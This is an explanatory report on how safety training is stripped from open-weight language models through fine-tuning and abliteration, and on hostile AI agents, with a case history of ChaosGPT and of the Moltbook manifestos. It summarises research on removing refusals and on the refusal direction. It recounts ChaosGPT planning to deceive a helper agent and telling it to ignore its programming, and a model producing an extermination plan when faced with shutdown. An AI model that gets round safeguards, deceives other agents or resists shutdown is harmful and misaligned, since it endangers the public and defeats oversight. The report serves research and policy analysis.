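# Stripping safety training from open-weight models to build hostile agents

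## What are open weights, safety training and AI agents?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Before releasing a language model, developers commonly give it safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights can undo that training. They can then turn the altered model into an AI agent by connecting it to software that lets it run programs, browse the web and work through a long task without supervision. If they also give it a destructive goal, such as crippling a hospital's computers, the agent is hostile. How dangerous it would be depends on how well the altered model works and on whether anyone with the means to build such an agent wants to. Both questions are unsettled, and people who argue about them often confuse distinct terms.

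### Weights and pre-training

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The model takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes numbers through the layers to produce a likely next token, and repeats the process for each token after that. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights are saved as a file.

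Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a single computer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released two open-weight models in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has about 117 billion weights in a file of 60.8 GiB (about 65 gigabytes) and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor of the kind found in data centres. The smaller one has about 21 billion weights and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

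In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer adjusts the model's weights until it predicts a huge amount of text well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's larger model was trained on trillions of tokens, which took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 240 years on one chip. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of this training for free.

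A model also gets most of its knowledge from pre-training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies for this and adds that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. The best way to keep a model from having some dangerous knowledge is therefore to leave that knowledge out of the pre-training text. OpenAI tried this with its 2025 models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company filtered out harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Such filtering is meant to limit what a model is able to say, and the next stage of training mostly affects which of those things it will say.

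### Safety training and how people undo it

A model that has only been pre-trained, called a base model, continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or write five more questions, because both patterns occur in its training data. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they show it examples of good answers and reward it for preferred outputs. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which means declining to answer them or carry them out. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers or carries out. OpenAI trained its 2025 models to refuse across a wide range of content and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals. In post-training, it also taught them to browse the web, run code and call other software. The models therefore learned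 both to refuse and to use tools after pre-training, building on knowledge they already had.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Most of it is harmless, such as adapting an open-weight model to handle a minority language better or to draft legal documents and medical notes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights frozen and trains only a small set of added numbers. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, this cut how many numbers had to be trained by a factor of 10,000.

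Fine-tuning can also remove refusals. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports experiments in which fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples removed refusals from two 2023 models. The altered models then answered kinds of harmful request that were not among the examples. The researchers took this as a sign that fine-tuning had removed a guardrail and exposed existing behaviour rather than teaching the models anything new. This is an inference from two models that are now three years old, but it fits the view that refusal is a fairly thin layer over pre-trained knowledge.

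Another method, abliteration, needs no training examples. It edits a model's weights to remove the internal signal that produces refusals. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes it as taking away the model's ability to say "no". An open-weight model that has lost its refusals by either method is a safety-stripped model, though sellers and users usually call it "uncensored". Researchers measure a model's safety gap, which is the difference between the harmful ability it shows with and without safety training. A model with no dangerous knowledge has almost no gap, however firmly it refuses. Researchers also measure tamper resistance, which is the effort needed to undo a model's safeguards by altering its weights.

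### Hosted models and downloaded copies

The most widely used AI products, including ChatGPT, run on hosted models, whose weights stay on computers that the provider controls. Users send requests through a website or an app, or from other programs through an application programming interface (API). Because every request and response passes through the provider's systems, the provider can filter both, keep logs, ask customers to identify themselves, and close accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

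When someone runs a downloaded copy of a model, the developer cannot see the requests and has no account to close. The developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but these are separate programs that the user can choose not to run. Only the safeguards trained into the weights are part of the model file, and fine-tuning and abliteration target these.

Developers also cannot take back an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in OpenAI's larger open-weight model, which had more than 3 million downloads a month by early 2026, the company could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to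 it. Sites that host model files can delete a model's page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a determined person will find another copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers need a different margin of safety for open releases because so few controls remain afterwards.

Jailbreaks also work on hosted models, and some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API without access to the weights. Stanford HAI found that fine-tuning through an API removed refusals as cheaply as fine-tuning a downloaded model did, and argued that such services bring the risks of closed models close to those of open ones. The argument is right about refusals but weaker on everything else, because the provider can still monitor what the customer does with the model and cut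 off access.

"Open-weight" is not quite the same as "open source", although news reports use the two interchangeably. Most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or training code, and some attach restrictive licences. The weights are enough to remove a model's refusals, so the difference hardly matters for that purpose.

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are still the most capable. The capability lag is the time it takes open-weight models to match a closed model's level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at less than a year in February 2026, and by October MIT Technology Review described it as a few months. When the lag is short, an ability that first appears behind a provider's filters is soon available in models that people can run without a provider.

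### How a model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions towards a goal. The software that supplies the tools, the memory and the repeated turns is called the scaffold, though some engineers call it a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, using the example of a user who asks for a diagram of a program's structure in its README, the text file that introduces a software project.

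The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, the project's location and, finally, the user's request. It sends this to the model, which returns a short piece of text in a fixed format, requesting a command that would display the README. The model cannot open a file, so the scaffold runs the command, adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt and sends it all back. The model then uses the README's contents to produce the next request. The rounds continue until the model returns an ordinary message, with no request in it, reporting that the diagram is in place. The scaffold shows this message to the user and stops. In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the loop starts again with the full history included in the prompt.

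A long job can take hundreds of such rounds. Each round adds to the prompt, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so the scaffold eventually replaces the history with a shorter version. Much of an agent's apparent persistence or memory comes from the scaffold managing the history in this way.

The goal enters this loop as a sentence in the prompt, and the scaffold works the same way whatever the goal is. In any round, the model can output a refusal instead of a tool request, which leaves the scaffold with nothing to run. Limits on what the agent may access or change are also part of the scaffold. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, but Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. A person who writes a scaffold for a hostile agent can leave these limits out.

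### What a hostile agent needs

A hostile agent is an agent to which a person has deliberately given a destructive goal. To do serious damage it needs four things.

- **A capable model.** It has to plan, write working code, notice its own errors and keep going over many steps. Fine-tuning can raise ability as well as remove refusals, and OpenAI lists the two separately among the things an attacker might do with its open-weight models.
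- **Willingness to comply.** The word describes behaviour and implies nothing about an inner life: given a harmful task, the model produces the next tool request and not a refusal.
- **A destructive goal.** In the ordinary case a person types it in.
- **Tools and resources.** The agent needs a scaffold, computers to run on, and whatever the plan calls for, such as network access, money, accounts or laboratory equipment.

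Capability, willingness and goal can, in principle, vary independently. A leading hosted model may be able to break into a company's network but refuse to try. A small safety-stripped model on a laptop may accept the same task and get lost after three commands. A model could also be highly capable and free of refusals but only translate recipes, because nobody has asked it for anything else. A high compliance rate is therefore no evidence of ability, and a high score on a test of hacking skill doesn't show what a model will agree to do. In practice, removing refusals might damage a model's abilities or change its behaviour in unintended ways, and only experiments can settle whether it does. Resources are less separable than the other three, since a capable enough agent might obtain some of them itself.

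People call three different things "evil" or "unaligned" AI, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to imagine changing the prompt. The first is a model that has lost only its tendency to refuse requests. It will attempt to write malware if asked, but if the request is for a birthday poem, it will write the poem.

A model told to pursue a harmful goal is a different case, and its safety training need not have been stripped. The person who built ChaosGPT in 2023 instructed an agent to destroy humanity. The agent's hostility came entirely from that instruction, so deleting it would remove the goal. A model whose refusals are intact may reject such an instruction, or accept it and refuse a later step.

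A model can also be trained to have a harmful goal. The tendency is then in the weights, so the model steers towards harm in many situations, including some where the user has asked for something harmless. Deleting a sentence from the prompt would not remove it. Such a model might be dangerous even to the person running it, in a way that a model that only follows instructions would not. Someone could try to produce one on purpose, or might conceivably produce one by accident while fine-tuning for something else. To show that a model has such a goal, researchers have to show that it behaves harmfully when nobody asks it to, not just that it answers harmful questions.

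## What happened when an agent was first told to destroy humanity?

In April 2023 an anonymous programmer told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and posted videos of its actions. It searched the web for weapons, failed to get help from another AI and wrote threatening tweets. ChaosGPT ran on one of OpenAI's hosted models, so it doesn't show how models behave without their safety training. The case still helps distinguish the obstacles a hostile agent faces, because removing refusals would have eliminated only one of them, and probably the least important.

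### Auto-GPT and the five goals

On 30 March 2023, Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released Auto-GPT, one of the first scaffolds that ordinary users could download. A user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, and connected it to a paid OpenAI account. The agent could then search the web, save notes to files as a kind of memory, run code, and start other GPT agents to do part of the work. Auto-GPT also had a "continuous mode", which kept the loop running until the agent reached its goals, though the program displayed a warning against using it.

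Six days after the release, a YouTube channel named ChaosGPT posted a video of an agent running in continuous mode. Its builder had given it the role of a destructive, power-hungry and manipulative AI. IFLScience's *An AI program is currently trying to destroy humanity* lists the agent's five goals: to wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and become immortal. Each goal came with a line of explanation, the first calling humans a threat to the AI's survival and the third saying that the AI takes pleasure in chaos.

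According to *ChaosGPT*, a forum post from that month, a human wrote only the agent's name, role and goals, and the rest of the session ran without intervention. Because those few lines already described a complete film villain, the menacing tone of what followed is only weak evidence of the model's own tendencies.

### What ChaosGPT did

Auto-GPT displayed the model's output in each round under headings such as "thoughts", "reasoning", "plan" and "criticism". The first plan, reproduced by Futurism, was to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about the results, and design strategies for including these weapons in long-term planning. The search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961 and the most powerful ever detonated. The output did not address how the agent could acquire such a weapon.

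ChaosGPT then started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research on deadly weapons. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* reports that the helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT produced a plan to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. This didn't work either, so ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

The agent also had a Twitter account. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, dates its first two tweets to 5 April, the day of the video. In one, the agent asked what would happen if it got a Tsar Bomba. In the other, it called human beings destructive and selfish and said that "we must eliminate them before they cause more harm to our planet". When Vice reported on the experiment two days later, the account had 19 followers, and the agent had affected the outside world only through those two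 tweets.

Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* covered a second video, which soon followed the first. In it, the model's output ranked the five goals by how achievable they were and put manipulation first, on the grounds that the agent might lack the power and resources to destroy humanity. The new plan was to read the replies to the agent's tweets, answer them to attract supporters, and research techniques for manipulating people. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* noted that the agent's output limited this manipulation to what the law allowed, an odd restriction given the other goals.

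The agent's attempts at manipulation were inept. The model's output included an intention to conceal its true aims, but the account then tweeted that the masses are easily swayed, with hashtags about domination and control. It told one user that humanity was doomed and promised another a reward under its rule. On 9 April it began trying to recruit internet personalities. Its following grew to about 2,600 by the time of Vice's second article and to 9,778 by 14 April, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Press coverage probably explains most of the growth, and there is no sign that any follower did anything on the agent's behalf.

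### GPT-3.5 or GPT-4?

Sources disagree about which model ran ChaosGPT. The Decoder reported that it was GPT-3.5, accessed through OpenAI's official API. Futurism and IFLScience both connected it to GPT-4, a stronger model that OpenAI had released the month before. But both were repeating the project's general description of Auto-GPT, which could use either model. Know Your Meme's account of the video's description mentions only a modified Auto-GPT and the official API. The Decoder's claim is the most specific, but the site gives no evidence for it.

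Which model ChaosGPT used affects how much we can conclude from its failure. If it was GPT-3.5, ChaosGPT was some way short of the best agent someone could have built even in April 2023, and the same model cooperated in one role and refused in the other. Either way, the models were closed.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the project as having "bypassed the AI's safety filters", which suggests more technical work than the accounts from the time do. The builder typed in a persona and some goals, and the model complied. Nobody altered the model, and nothing in those accounts points to an elaborate jailbreak.

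### What stopped it

ChaosGPT had two of the four things a hostile agent needs: a destructive goal from the start, and a main model that complied, at least with web searches and tweets. It lacked the other two, ability and resources.

The agent's most obvious weakness was planning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that it could not form successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. Agents built on Auto-GPT had similar trouble with harmless work. They often got stuck repeating sub-tasks they had already done, and small errors built up because each round depended on the output of the last. When a journalist asked Auto-GPT to find a public figure's email address, it did not find the right one.

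*AI Safety Newsletter #2*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, judged that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons. It had no money, laboratory or accomplices, but it had internet access and could run code. Those are a human hacker's basic tools, and ChaosGPT used them to read about bombs. Its apparent lack of means was therefore partly a lack of skill, and a better model with the same tools might have got further.

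The third obstacle was the helper's refusal, the only one of the three that a safety-stripped model would remove. It had little effect on ChaosGPT, because the helper's job was to look up weapons and ChaosGPT did that itself. Without the refusal, the agent would have had a more cooperative research assistant, but its plan would have been just as poor.

The experiment did not test how the agent would run on downloaded weights. OpenAI could have closed the builder's account at any time, and the builder paid for each round of a loop designed to run indefinitely. GPT-4 then cost at least three cents per thousand tokens of input and six per thousand of output. A person running a downloaded model needs hardware and electricity but no provider's permission. The agent's planning was limited by the technology of 2023, and current agents, including open-weight ones, handle much longer tasks.

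### A joke or a warning?

Reactions were split roughly between amusement and unease. A user on Auto-GPT's Discord server shared the video with the comment "This is not funny", and Vice's reporter disagreed. Futurism found the experiment worrying mainly because of the human motives behind it. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called it an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each do something alone, so it happens if even one of them decides to do it. The Center argued that if AI systems that can cause severe harm become widely available, a single person asking for that harm is enough.

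The timing supports this argument, since it took less than a week for somebody to give the new scaffold the worst goal they could think of. But the builder never said publicly whether the goal was serious, and the presentation, from the name to the YouTube channel, suggests a stunt. Someone willing to do this with an agent that can only tweet might well not do it with one that could hurt people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* predicts more committed imitators and points out that some prominent technologists see AI as humanity's rightful successor, but holding that view is very different from building a weapon.

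A scaffold runs an instruction the same way whether its builder is joking or sincere. In 2023 this was harmless only because the agent worked poorly. A more capable agent in continuous mode could do harm even if its builder meant the instruction as a joke.

### Hostile instructions in the laboratory

Researchers have since given models similar instructions, but mostly to see what they would write. *RogueGPT* (2024) tested a version of ChatGPT, another closed model, customised with a self-interested ethical framework. In a scenario where humans were about to shut it down, it produced a two-month plan for exterminating them. The researchers had already told the model that extermination was its only way to survive, which makes the result less striking. The plan was text in a chat, and no actions followed.

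*Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?* (2025) was more systematic and built a benchmark, a standard set of test items, for threatening output. The researchers wrote one set of instructions that told a model to be loyal to humans and another that made it humanity's enemy. Sample outputs describe attacks on power grids, transport and food supplies, followed by human extinction. Many novels contain similar lists of catastrophes. A model can write that it will break into the world's military systems without being able to hack, so a test like this measures willingness to produce hostile text, not the ability to carry out the threats.

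### The Moltbook manifestos

The closest thing to a public sequel came in January 2026 on Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents, where an agent called "Evil" posted a manifesto calling for a "total purge" of humanity. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* reported that the post drew tens of thousands of upvotes but little discussion, and that another agent mocked it as edgy. The manifesto seems to have had no consequences beyond news coverage.

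It isn't clear that an AI wrote the post. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* cites the blogger Scott Alexander's observation that human owners can tell their agents what to post about and even how to word it. According to Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found that he could edit any post on Moltbook and that nobody could verify whether a given post came from an agent or a person posing as one. The site claimed more than 1.6 million registered agents in early February. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind them, and Nagli said he had used his own agent to register a million users.

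Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how much of the content on Moltbook came from people. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a scaffold that wakes an agent at regular intervals. An agent left alone therefore posts in a steady rhythm, which is disrupted when a human prompts it. From this evidence, Li concluded that the viral stories about agents declaring hostility to humanity were "overwhelmingly human-driven". *The Moltbook Illusion* also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

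This method could undercount human influence, because an owner can write a villainous persona once and then leave the agent to post on schedule, much as ChaosGPT's builder did. The timing would look autonomous even though the hostility came from a person. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026), a study of agents on an open social network, includes a possible example, in which an agent calls on other machines to enslave humanity in language full of muskets, bugles and bayonet charges. This reads like a model playing an old soldier, a role more likely assigned by a person than invented by the model.

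### No known run on open weights

A limited search of news reports and research papers found no open-weight agent, safety-stripped or otherwise, whose owner had publicly told it to destroy humanity. The nearest case is a 2024 experiment, *Applying refusal vector ablation to a Llama 3 70B agent*, which gave short harmful tasks to an agent built on a safety-stripped version of Meta's open-weight model. A commenter below it proposed putting the model in a scaffold like Auto-GPT, connecting it to the internet and letting it pursue a long-term goal, which would be much closer to ChaosGPT. The commenter doubted that the model would be competent at this.

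The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. ChaosGPT became famous because its builder wanted an audience and filmed it. Someone who seriously set out to build a hostile agent would have good reason to keep it quiet, and Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* notes that developers cannot monitor models that run locally. If the agent failed as badly as ChaosGPT did, probably nobody else would notice.

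## How easily are refusals removed from open-weight models?

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove its refusals within hours, often minutes, for $200 or less. Four papers demonstrated this in October 2023, six months after ChaosGPT, and by the following summer the cost had fallen to a few dollars. Refusals are not consistently harder to remove from newer models than from older ones. However, the experiments show only that the altered models will answer harmful questions in a chat, and few of the researchers checked whether the answers were any good.

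### The first demonstrations

Most of the early experiments used Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes three stages of safety training. Meta first trained the models on examples of safe answers to harmful prompts. It then trained a separate model to score answers for safety, and rewarded Llama 2 for high scores. Finally, Meta had the models answer prompts that included an instruction to be safe and responsible, and trained them to answer the same way without the instruction.

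In *Shadow Alignment* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested how few examples it would take to undo safety training. They fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, including Meta and the Chinese company Baichuan, on 100 harmful questions with answers. This took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Before and after fine-tuning, they asked each model 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, topics they had kept out of the fine-tuning examples. The models gave harmful answers to between 0% and 25.5% of these questions before fine-tuning, and to between 98% and 99.5% afterwards.

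Training on just 50 examples was enough to make the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat give harmful answers 93% of the time. The figure was 99.5% with 100 examples and 100% with 2,000. Meta had used about 100,000 examples to train the model to refuse.

The effect also extended well beyond the fine-tuning examples, which were single questions and answers in English. The altered 13-billion-weight model gave harmful answers to 98.5% of the test questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The unaltered model had answered none of the questions in English, but about 19% in each of the other two languages. The fine-tuning therefore carried over to other languages more completely than Meta's safety training had.

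In the same month, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could make models comply with many harmful requests. Stanford HAI's policy brief is based on these experiments. The researchers collected 330 harmful requests covering uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, had GPT-4 grade each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and measured the share of answers that scored 5. Ten examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, at a cost of less than 20 cents. For the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to only 50%. Fifty examples raised it to 80%, and 100 raised it no further.

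Yang and colleagues had reached 98.5% on the same Llama model with 100 examples of their own. Part of the gap probably comes from grading, since they counted any answer that broke the rules, not just the most harmful ones. Percentages from different papers in this field are rarely comparable, even for the same model.

Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning weakened refusals even when nobody was trying to remove them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers, of the sort developers use to make models more helpful. The share of Llama 2's answers rated most harmful rose from below 1% to between 12% and 19%, depending on the collection. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share rose from about 5% to 24% with one collection and 32% with another. The researchers suggest that a model may lose some of its safety training as it learns something new,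 or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for refusal. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to summarise documents could unknowingly end up with one that refuses much less.

This also makes it hard to identify malicious users by inspecting their training examples. Ten examples that taught obedience but contained nothing harmful raised the rate to 87% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 72% for Llama 2. None of the content filters the researchers tried flagged these examples. Such filters only matter for hosted models anyway.

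### The larger Llama 2 models

At the end of October, a group that included members of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous uses of AI, published two papers on larger models. For *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat. Its refusal rate on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful instructions, fell from 99% to 2%, and to zero when the researchers allowed three attempts at each instruction. They also compiled 783 harmful questions of their own and had three contractors check the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The altered model complied about 99.5% of the time in most categories and 90% of the time when asked for hate speech.

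In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight version, the most capable open-weight model when it was released. They used low-rank adaptation, the form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power, on one graphics processor. Their budget was again under $200, including generating the training examples. The original model refused 744 of the 783 questions, and the altered one refused 5. A simple jailbreak was much less reliable, since the unaltered Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35% to 55% of the AdvBench instructions with it.

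Gade and colleagues compared the cost of removal with what Meta had spent. Pre-training the 13-billion-weight model took computing time worth about $553,000 at rental prices, more than 2,700 times their own budget. Meta had also hired over 350 people for the first stage of safety training alone. The main argument of both papers is that once a developer publishes weights, someone with almost no resources can remove the safeguards and keep the capabilities that were expensive to produce.

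Both groups kept their altered weights and training examples private. By then, however, other people had publicly released an "uncensored" model based on Llama 2 13B, which refused 13% of the AdvBench instructions at the first attempt. They had removed less of the safety training than the researchers had from their model.

### From $200 to small change

*Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), published by Palisade Research in July, repeated the exercise on Meta's next generation of models. With the fine-tuning method that was then standard in industry, removing the refusals from Llama 3 8B took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Newer methods cut the time to one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B model, each on a single graphics processor. The 8B model could also be altered in half an hour on a free cloud service.

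According to Volkov, removing a model's safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. These figures mix different models and methods, so they aren't a careful measurement, but general improvements in fine-tuning explain most of the drop. People developed these improvements for ordinary purposes, such as fitting a large model onto cheap hardware. As long as customising a model keeps taking less compute, removing its safety training will too.

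Volkov expected the price to fall a further two- to tenfold in 2025, but even a drop from $2.50 to 25 cents would hardly matter to anyone planning to do this. Preparation is a bigger obstacle than the computing bill, because someone has to choose a method, assemble examples and check that it worked. But one person can do this for everyone else, since the fine-tuning produces a file of less than 100 megabytes that other people can attach to their own copies of the model. A good safety-stripped version of Llama 3 70B was publicly available within 20 days, so most users only had to download it.

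### Why a few examples are enough

A hundred fine-tuning examples cannot teach a model much, and Yang and colleagues included none about malware. The altered models answered questions about malware anyway, so their answers must have drawn on pre-training, and the original safety training had suppressed this material without deleting it. Studies of models' internal workings suggest the same. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites one in which training against toxic output taught the model to bypass its toxic ability but did not remove it.

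Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that suppression mostly affects the beginning of an answer. This may make it easier to undo than if it affected the whole answer. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B with the base models they were made from, measuring how much the two versions' predictions of the next token differed at each position in a harmful answer. The predictions differed widely over the first few tokens and only slightly after that. The chat models had learned to open with a stock phrase. Llama 2 began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

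An opening like this has a large effect because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and it learns in pre-training that helpful instructions seldom follow "I cannot". The researchers tested this idea on the base models, which had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model normally gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests. When the researchers made its responses begin with a refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%.

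When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2-Chat produced harmful content 42% of the time. With ten tokens, it did so more than half the time. After the first few tokens, the safety-trained model behaved much like the untrained one.

This explains why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. A training algorithm makes its largest corrections where the model's predictions are furthest from the examples. If a model almost always opens with a refusal, the largest corrections are to the first few words of a compliant answer. Qi and colleagues tracked Llama 2-Chat through fine-tuning one training step at a time. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22% after two steps, 76% after four and 88% after six.

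Developers' usual methods unintentionally make safety training shallow, meaning that it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. People who write example conversations don't write ones in which the assistant gives half a recipe for a bomb and then changes its mind. Reward training has the same gap because the algorithm scores answers that the model itself produces, and once those all begin with a refusal, there are no harmful continuations to penalise. To fill this gap, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer then got the model to continue it only 3% of the time, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed the refusals.

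Two more recent papers broadly support this account. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method of safety training with a staged one on three models, and found that the staged method suppressed harmful content about three times as strongly over the whole answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when models were already well into a harmful answer, their internal activity still carried a signal that the text was harmful, and that this signal became clearer as the answer went on. The signal was easiest to read after inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without such a prompt, it did little to stop the answer.

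### The refusal direction

The shallowness of safety training explains why fine-tuning works so fast. Abliteration exploits another weakness, which concerns how models represent refusal internally.

As a language model processes a token, it passes a list of numbers, often several thousand, from layer to layer. Just as two numbers can mark a point on a map, this list marks a point in a space with many more dimensions. A direction in this space, like north-east on a map, is a fixed way in which the numbers change together. Harmful and harmless requests produce points that cluster in different regions, and a line from the middle of the harmless cluster to the middle of the harmful one gives a direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that in each of 13 chat models, a single direction of this kind largely governs whether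 the model refuses.

The researchers established this with two opposite experiments. In one, they erased the direction from the models' activity, which is like deleting the east–west coordinate of every place on a map while keeping the north–south one. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions then answered many of them. In the other, the researchers pushed the activity further along the direction while the models processed harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

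The yoga experiment is more informative than the erasure experiment, because erasing almost anything important from a model might disrupt its refusals. Adding the direction also produces refusals where there were none, so the direction seems to be part of the refusal mechanism and not merely something the mechanism depends on.

Abliteration permanently removes the direction in a model's activations that mediates refusal, by editing the weights so that no layer can write to it. Arditi and colleagues estimated that this would cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. They tested 13 models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, so the weakness was not limited to one developer's methods.

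The same direction also helps to explain a kind of jailbreak in which a string of apparent nonsense, added to the end of a harmful request, causes a model to comply. In a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the researchers found that one such string sharply reduced activity along the refusal direction, to close to the level seen with harmless requests. They tested only one string on one model and present the result as preliminary.

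The results were less uniform on a harder test that compared abliteration with jailbreaks. After the edit, Alibaba's Qwen models complied with roughly 80% of the requests. The Llama 2 models complied with only 4% to 23% when the prompt included Meta's default instructions, which tell the model to be safe, and with 61% to 80% without them. Someone running their own copy can leave the instructions out, so they offer little protection, but their effect shows that erasing one direction did not remove every source of refusal.

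It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect, and acknowledge that it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name. Later work suggests that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a 2025 experiment in which models still recognised a request as harmful after a jailbreak suppressed refusal. It also describes another 2025 paper that found families of directions, any of which can control refusal.

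*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including cases where a model declines because a request is unclear or beyond its abilities. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect: it answered fewer harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. Erasing directions left several components of refusal in place. A single direction is therefore too simple a description of how models refuse, though the evidence still largely supports the claim that removing one direction eliminates most refusals.

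### Are newer and larger models harder to strip?

Developers have had more than two years to respond to these findings, and some people who strip models believe they have done so. The creator of a recent abliteration method reported that the established methods, which look for a refusal direction, work well on older models but increasingly fail on the latest ones. In November 2026, Young tested this on five pairs of models, each made up of an older and a newer release from the same family. Young applied three or four direction-erasing methods to every model, along with the recent method, which adjusts the weights by trial and error without assuming that refusal lies in a particular direction. Each method had the same limited number of attempts and the same cap on how far it could change the model's behaviour. An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts.

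Across the pairs, the newer model kept between 1 percentage point fewer and 37 points more refusals than its predecessor under the direction-based methods. Under the newer method, the range was from 26 points fewer to 34 points more. Only the OLMo family's 37-point increase under the direction-based methods held up in both of the ways Young accounted for random variation between runs.

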